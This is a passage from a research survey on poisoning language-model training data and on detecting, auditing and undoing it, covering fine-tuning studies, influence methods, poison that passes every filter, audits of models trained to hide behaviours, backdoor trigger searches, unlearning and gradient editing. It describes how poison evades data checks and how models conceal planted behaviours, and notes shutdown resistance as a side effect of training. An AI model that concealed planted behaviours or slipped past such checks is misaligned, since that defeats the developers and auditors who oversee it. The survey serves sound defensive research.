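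The best evidence that small models are good stand-ins for larger ones comes from fine-tuning. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches with a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find 6,575 datasets, each of about 150 examples, that changed the model's behavior on unrelated subjects. For instance, one dataset of everyday questions led the model to apologize repeatedly when criticized. They then fine-tuned five other models on each dataset. The effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets, and in a model about eight times as large as the original for 82%.

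However, the effects that were hardest to predict from the data were less likely to transfer. Among datasets whose effect every automated reviewer missed, only 53% affected all five models, compared with 84% of those whose effect the reviewers predicted correctly. Some effects also failed to reappear when the researchers repeated the training. Because the search kept only datasets that affected the small model, the study can't show how often a dataset would affect a larger model but not a small one.

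*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depended on both its size and how far pretraining had progressed. This suggests that a short trial run with a small model could give a misleading picture of how poison would affect the full run, although the experiments used gibberish and switches from English to French rather than false claims.

Narrow training shifts a model's activations, and that shift may give developers a clue when they don't know what to ask. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes a test that compared the trained model with a version that had not yet had any chat training, so the difference also included everything the chat training had changed. The subject of the narrow training was still detectable in models trained on synthetic documents. The same approach might show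 that a trial model had learned something about bridges before anyone thought to ask about them.

How well this works depends on how the model was made. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that changing how the data for test models was generated could make the planted behaviour harder to read from the models' internals. So a clear trace is good evidence that the model learned something, but the lack of one doesn't show that the data is safe.

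### Predicting the effect without training

Other methods try to predict what a dataset would teach a model without training on it. People are not very good at this. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each one would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right 86% of the time, but it picked the behaviour the dataset was built to cause only 57% of the time. Many of its other correct answers came from repeatedly choosing resistance to being shut down, a common side effect.

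Frontier models did worse when they had to predict whether a given problem would appear at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for predicting whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. It scored each method by how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Frontier models that only read the data before giving a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

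A more structured method scored 0.801. An AI agent read 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and wrote a report on any harmful patterns. A second step rated how consistently and broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how often the failure had appeared after other training runs and how often the target model already showed it.

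Chen and colleagues also used these predictions to remove examples from an ordinary chat dataset. The resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. The researchers tested only fine-tuning sets of 1,000 examples and list pretraining and deliberately disguised data as open problems. Their method predicts known kinds of failure, so it would need a separate question to predict a false belief about a bridge.

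In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked training data using a model's activations instead of an AI reader. They ran the model on each training example, recorded its activations at the last token and averaged them over the dataset. To imitate the effect of training, they then added this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. This took about 450 seconds on one chip for a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

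They tried it on four datasets that looked harmless but were designed to make the model favour something. These were the percentages of answers that named the favoured thing:

| Planted favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

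The predictions were close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, but a developer who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which result was best. Every example in these datasets was part of the attack. Wang and colleagues didn't test mixtures with normal data, which they expect to be harder.

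Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied preference data, in which each question has a better and a worse answer. They broke a model's activations into recognisable concepts and tested which appeared more often in the better answers. This produces a list of things the model might learn, such as flattery or a more elaborate style. In one experiment, they altered 5% of the examples to teach a chosen trait and could then greatly reduce how much of it the model learned. But they already knew which trait they had planted, so the experiment didn't test whether a developer would find an unknown one. Web documents don't come in better and worse pairs, so the method would need a different comparison for pretraining.

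Wrapped documents could mislead all of these methods because each depends on how a model reads the text, and a model that reads a disclaimer correctly can still learn the claim below it. A forecaster that gave the disclaimer its ordinary meaning might wrongly predict that the model would reject the claim. If the forecast uses activations from the last token, a disclaimer at the end of a document could influence it especially strongly. Developers could remove the disclaimers before forecasting, but they would still need some training runs to check the forecasts.

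### Why influence methods need a known behaviour

Influence methods estimate how much each training document contributed to something a model does. They seem well suited to finding poison, but they can't begin until someone has named the behaviour. In simplified form, the influence of a document *z* on a query *q* is

influence(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(*z*)

Here *g* is a text's gradient, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. The score is high if training on the document would move the parameters in the same direction as training on the query. Calculating *g*(*q*) requires a query, such as the sentence "The Quillmere Bridge opened in May 1931". The formula also uses the parameters of a trained model, so it can't be applied before any training. A trial model could provide the parameters, and claim grouping could suggest the queries.

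Even with the right query, influence scores often give poor results for facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, to check what the scores should find. They then ranked about five million sentences. At best, 35% of the top ten results mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top results from one method mentioned only one part. Repeating all the reported experiments would take about 730 hours of GPU time, even though the models were tiny by current standards.

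Influence methods can do better when an attack has a clear target. *f-INE* (2025) poisoned instructions to make a model more negative about Joe Biden, then used test questions about Biden to trace the effect back to the training data. The method ranked over 60% of the poisoned instructions in the top fifth of the dataset, compared with 44% for an earlier method and about 20% for a random ranking. That is useful for an investigation, but the top fifth of a billion documents would be 200 million. Honest documents that repeat the false claim to refute it would probably also rank highly, since their text would move the model in much the same direction.

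### Poison that looks harmless to every check

Some poisoned data contains almost nothing that a content check can detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built fine-tuning datasets that looked like ordinary questions and answers but made models favour a particular country, religion or politician. The attack survived 11 data-level defences. In the main tests, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and the filters flagged clean data at about the same rate. One filter was a language model that the researchers had told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted.

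Rewriting every answer with another model also didn't reliably stop the attack. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped it for only one of the four targets. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), the same researchers write that they can't identify the poison in the data even when they know the target.

Less subtle poison can also go undetected. In a test reported in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make a model leak private training data, with 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. They tried to detect the poison with three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example, but most configurations found none of it.

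The attack by Draganov and colleagues is mainly a threat to fine-tuning, because its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and most of the experiments used only poisoned examples. Someone posting on the web could not poison nearly that large a share of a pretraining corpus.

Wrapped documents should be easier to detect, because they have to state the false claim openly and often. A program can extract that claim, count how many documents repeat it and ask a trial model about it. But someone who can supply a whole fine-tuning dataset and only wants to change a model's attitude towards something could use a method that doesn't state such a claim or need a disclaimer.

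## If wrapped poison gets through, how can it be found or made harmless?

An auditor who suspects a particular false claim can usually find it by asking the model about it, although a right answer doesn't prove that the poison had no effect. Finding a claim that nobody suspects is much harder. If a developer flags documents before training, deleting them or rewriting them correctly looks better than adding a label. A newer method edits the training gradient so that the model learns the content as fiction. It worked well, but it has been tried on only one small model.

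### Wrong answers, mostly right decisions

Tian and Rizoiu, in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model's answer about a fact predicts how it uses the fact. They continued training eight models, of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on short statements about capitals. For some countries, 1,000 of the statements named the wrong city, as in "The capital of France is Berlin". A matched copy of each model was trained on true statements in the same positions. None of the text had disclaimers.

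For the direct test, the researchers checked whether the model gave the true or the planted capital a higher probability as the ending of five differently worded sentences. They also had the model play a game:

1. A board shows eight cities, which are the true capital, the planted one and six others.
2. A program asks the model seven true-or-false questions about whether the country's capital is among four named cities. The model doesn't see the board.
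3. The program picks the city that best fits the seven answers. One wrong answer is never enough to change the pick.

The program always follows the same rule, so its picks can change only if the model's answers do. These are the results in percentages:

| Model | Direct test: planted capital preferred | Game: planted city picked after true / false training | Game: true capital picked after true / false training |
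|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 56.5 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 / 5.6 | 88.7 / 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 / 4.9 | 91.4 / 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 / 6.8 | 84.7 / 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 / 2.8 | 95.8 / 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 / 13.4 | 88.1 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 / 6.4 | 84.2 / 78.9 |

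In the direct test, the models preferred the planted capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. In the game, false training raised planted picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game tolerates a wrong answer, but that explains only part of the gap. On single questions whose answers differed between the two capitals, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the planted one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% after true training. The planted fact seems to have had less influence when the question looked unlike the training sentences.

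A direct question can therefore exaggerate the damage, but counting only how often the model picks the planted answer can understate it. After training on false claims, Gemma picked the true capital 26.4 points less often, but picked the planted one only 10.3 points more often. When some of the model's answers fit Paris, the true capital, and others fit Berlin, the planted one, the city that best matches all of them can be a third. An auditor who looked only for Berlin would miss those errors.

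### Facts that pass the test

Poison can also affect a model's decisions when the model answers the direct question correctly. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, counting each country in each training run as one case. Those 15 cases still accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the planted one, and for 12 of the 18 in the larger model. Retraining on true statements with a different random seed produced only about 3 such switches in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger.

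A model can pass a factual test while only slightly favoring the true answer over the planted one. In the smaller model, the true capital's average lead among passing facts fell from 18.4 to 0.15, measured in log probability per token. At 0.15, the true capital is only about 1.2 times as probable per token as the planted one. An auditor should therefore record the size of the lead as well as which answer wins. The auditor should still test decisions separately, because the lead did not consistently predict, across models and doses, which countries' decisions would change.

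Auditors also need a model for comparison, since ordinary training can affect decisions too. Tian and Rizoiu had a matching model trained on truthful data for each model they tested. A developer who finds poison in a finished model usually has no matching model, though an earlier saved version might serve as a rough substitute.

### The story outlasts the number

The same study includes a test with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

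Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text, with three models for each version. They then gave each model 12 requests for things like summaries, opinions and public briefings. Ten didn't mention arson.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
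|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Only seven of the 15 false assertions gave the number 183. Others said police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people, so an auditor who searched for "183" would have missed eight of the 15 assertions.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the training passages described arrests for arson, the models asserted arson arrests in 58% of answers if the number was 24 and in 67% if it was 183. When the passages described charges over allegedly deliberate fires, the models never asserted arson arrests, whichever number was used. Each figure comes from only 12 answers, but the difference between the two wordings appeared in all three training runs.

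### Rewriting a claim instead of labelling it

The corrected posts largely kept the arson story out of the models' answers, which is encouraging for developers who would rather rewrite a suspicious document than delete it. But changing the figure from 183 to 24 and leaving "arrested for arson" in place would have kept the wording from which the models learned the false story. A fact-check that corrects one detail but repeats a rumour's wording has the same problem.

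Correcting the posts still left many errors in the models' answers. Models trained on corrected posts got the number of people charged wrong as often as models trained on the false posts, often giving 14 instead of 24. Models trained on neutral text made this mistake far less, probably because their training gave them little reason to state a number. Training on accurate rewrites can therefore leave a model with a vague and partly wrong version of the truth in place of the harmful false story.

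Tian and Rizoiu didn't test posts with a disclaimer, so their result doesn't show that rewriting works better than labelling. The case for rewriting combines their result with that of Slocum and colleagues, whose disclaimers hardly reduced belief in plausible claims. An advantage for rewriting would make sense, because training rewards the model for predicting the false words under a label but the true ones in a rewrite. But the bushfire result comes from one small model and one claim, and the number of false assertions after training on the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across runs.

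Rewriting also requires knowing the truth. A rewriter can look up how many people the police charged, but for an invented subject like the Quillmere Bridge, the rewriter can only work the denial into the story or leave the claim out.

### Asking for surprising beliefs

All of these tests require the auditor to know which claim to check. Slocum and colleagues found that they could often reveal an implanted claim without naming its subject by asking the model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs.

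The question probably worked because of how the training documents were written. Words that express surprise appeared much more often in these generated documents than in ordinary web text, so the model learned to associate the claim with being surprising. A poisoner who writes in the flat tone of an encyclopedia would leave no such association. Some real rumours come with words like "shocking", but so do many true stories.

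The researchers also told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on something false and asked what it was. Models sometimes named the implanted claim, especially when a second model helped by asking questions over four turns. But they named it about as often when told that the information was true, so naming it showed only that training had made the subject prominent, not that they doubted the claim. Mixing in ordinary web text and putting a tag before each document almost stopped models from naming the claim.

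Poison would be far more diluted in a pretraining corpus than in a fine-tuning dataset. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, adding just one ordinary text for every ten training documents made the subject of the training much harder to read from the model's activations. An audit that looks for an unusually prominent subject may therefore detect poison in a fine-tuning dataset but miss it in web pages used for pretraining.

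An auditor could use the disclaimers in wrapped documents to look for poison. They could prompt the model with a common disclaimer, generate many continuations and count which subjects recur. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a model trained on the whole web would also continue the disclaimer with many honest fact-checks and short stories.

### How well broader audits work

Having a model continue many different texts is a promising approach in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from sample conversations. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit their behaviour. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding.

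With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best, at 58.0%, when another model wrote varied text openings for the test model to continue. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the test models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from synthetic documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A method that does well on models trained with synthetic documents could do much worse on a model poisoned in another way. The test models also had hidden behaviours rather than false beliefs.

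Backdoors are a different problem, because the auditor has to find the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could be done on about 800 models with planted backdoors. They assumed the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about and has the model's weights, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. Instead they found general jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

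Trying candidate words one at a time identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger in the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A real auditor would first have to think of the trigger. An auditor looking for a false belief doesn't need a trigger, but still has to think of asking about the right subject.

### Retraining on the truth

Once an auditor has found a false belief, further training on unrelated text may not remove it. After Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned Qwen models this way, the models began their answers with the planted city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

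Training on the true statements worked much better, at least for the facts themselves. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones in the training data, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But in the game they picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models that had the same extra training picked it 88.4% of the time.

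The planted belief had not come back, since only 25 of 825 picks were the planted capital. The same models had also scored 81 to 94% in the game before the correction, when they still preferred the false capitals in the direct test. After the correction, they answered "true" about half the time, whatever the right answer was. They did badly even on questions where believing in either capital would lead to the same answer. The correction seems to have damaged their ability to answer this kind of question, and the study doesn't establish why that happened only to the poisoned models.

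The damage was much smaller when the false statements were mixed with true ones, as they would be on the web. Corrected models then scored 82.7% in the game, down from 88.8%, and their scores did not consistently fall more than those of clean models. With Llama and Gemma, clean models also lost the ability to make these decisions after the extra training, so the poison may not have caused the loss. The severe result comes from three runs of one small model, but it is a good reason to test a corrected model on tasks as well as facts.

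Supplying the facts in the prompt is a simpler fix. With the bushfire facts in the prompt, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts claimed there had been arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of people charged. An assistant that looks things up before answering may therefore hide some of the poison's effects without changing the model itself.

### Unlearning the documents

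Unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 3,000 passages with false facts about 50 famous people. This lowered its accuracy on facts about them from 65.8% to as little as 44.5%. They then applied three unlearning methods, using the false passages and some ordinary web text but no correct facts about these people.

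The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training by making the words of the passages less probable. It reduced accuracy further, to 38.0%, because it spoiled some of the right answers that had survived the false training. Where the model was already wrong, gradient ascent often replaced one wrong answer with another. Negative preference optimisation treats the passages as examples of bad answers and changes the model less as it becomes less likely to produce them. This method raised accuracy to 63.9%, nearly the original level. Evidently the false training had suppressed most of the right answers without erasing them.

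This repair was probably easier than it would be after pretraining, because the unlearning changed the same small adapter that had learned the false facts. When Rezaei and colleagues corrupted the model's knowledge more broadly, by putting famous people's names into unrelated articles, none of the methods helped much. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of unlearning, cites tests in which existing methods often failed to remove poisoned behaviour even with every poisoned example available.

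Nobody seems to have tested unlearning on wrapped documents. Two of the three unlearning methods worked better when the researchers gave them only the false facts, without the true text around them. Removing the disclaimers first would probably help, since the model might otherwise unlearn the denial too.

### Editing the gradient

A developer who finds suspicious documents before training could instead change what the model learns from them. Penman does this with small neural networks called Goggles, which edit the gradient at each training step. The aim is for a model to learn that the Quillmere Bridge is fictional, even from a story about the bridge that has no disclaimer.

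The method trains a small adapter attached to a frozen model, Qwen3-8B. For each token in a document, the editor receives three inputs:

- the activations going into a part of the adapter, which reflect what the text is about;
- the gradient arriving there, which shows what ordinary training would change;
- the adapter's current output, which reflects what it has already learned.

From these it calculates a correction *r* and adds it to the ordinary gradient *g*, so the adapter learns from *g* + *r*.

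The editor has to learn which corrections work, and this takes two training loops. The inner loop trains an adapter on documents about a false or invented claim, with the editor changing each gradient. The outer loop then tests the result and improves the editor. It asks the model questions about the claim and compares its answers with those of a teacher, which is the same Qwen model with the source text and a note calling it fictional in its prompt. The method thus makes use of the fact that models understand disclaimers well when they read them in a prompt. The outer loop minimises

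loss = difference from the teacher on the claim + difference from the original model on unrelated questions

The second term discourages the editor from making the model call everything fictional. Tracking the effect of every edit through a long training run would take too much memory, so the outer loop replays only three steps at a time. Penman also lengthened the inner runs gradually. In a longer run, an editor trained only on short ones lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from about 70% to 12%.

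Penman trained the editor on about 40,000 generated documents on some 4,000 subjects, plus four larger sets of documents, then froze it and used it to train new adapters on claims that weren't in its training data. Models trained with ordinary gradients on documents with disclaimers called the content fictional in about 9% of answers. Models trained with the editor on documents without disclaimers did so in about 91%. The basic version of the editor averaged slightly less, at 88%, with scores of 94% for Ed Sheeran's Olympic win, 76% for the invented dentist, 89% for the novelists and 94% for the mixed set. A version that taught the model to attribute the documents to a safety test by a named organisation scored between 90 and 99%. Neither version noticeably lowered general test scores.

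Training one editor took about 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A developer would need a new editor for each model, each adapter set-up and each type of message, though one editor can handle any number of documents. For a single known claim, it may be easier to train the model directly to imitate the teacher's answers. This method scored 95% for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist, but it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject.

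The evidence covers only one 8-billion-parameter model with small adapters. The editor also stopped working when the learning rate was lower than the one it had trained with. Penman lists as open questions whether the method works on larger models, when all of a model's parameters are trained, or during pretraining, so the method isn't ready to protect a pretraining run.

### What to do with a suspicious document

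The right choice depends partly on how often the developer's suspicions are wrong. In the earlier example of a very good detector, only one flag in 4,200 was correct. Deleting the wrongly flagged documents would remove 0.1% of the corpus. Running them through a gradient editor would teach the model that about a million honest documents are fiction, which could do far more harm than the poison. Labelling them false would be risky for the same reason, if the labels worked.

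Rewriting may be cheaper than it sounds. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents of around 500 tokens with a small commercial model, or a fifth of a cent each. At that price, it would cost about $68,000 to rewrite the roughly 34 million web pages in the earlier example that discuss something harmful without promoting it. Longer pages would add to the cost, as would checking the facts, which is the difficult part.

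A developer can also leave the document in and add true text to outweigh it. Tian and Rizoiu's runs with the two smallest Qwen models suggest how much true text this might take. Their training data always included 465 true statements about each capital. The models preferred the planted capital 54.5% of the time when there were 500 false statements, and every time when there were 1,000. The true statements therefore had to roughly match the false ones in number, even though the models would have seen most of these capitals in pretraining. Churina and colleagues' models withstood a larger share of false statements, so the necessary ratio varies.

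| Option | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Loses any true text in the document, including honest corrections | Strong for hazardous biology, where filtering brought a model's test score down to about chance |
| Rewrite correctly | A language model to do the rewriting and a reliable source for the facts | Promising, but from one claim in one small model, with many wrong details left |
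| Label as false | Almost nothing | Poor for plausible claims, unless the text is a chat with an instruction to pretend |
| Outweigh with true text | Perhaps as many true statements as false ones, or more | Good for well-known facts in small models, little for invented subjects |
| Edit the gradient | About 190 GPU-hours per editor, and accurate flags | Good on four sets of claims, but only in one 8-billion-parameter model |

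Deleting a page that makes a false claim is the sensible default for a pretraining corpus, because one page among billions is rarely worth saving. Rewriting makes more sense for fact-checks, which developers have good reason to keep. The rewritten version could give the right answer first and avoid repeating the false claim in its original words.

There are fewer options for hazardous instructions. Adding true text can't counteract them, because they are already true, and a model that learned them as fiction could still repeat them to someone who wanted to use them. Rewriting the text would help only if it removed the instructions. For examples of harmful behaviour, the special tokens used in inoculation experiments are better labels than ordinary warnings, but they need far more preparation and don't remove the behaviour from the model.
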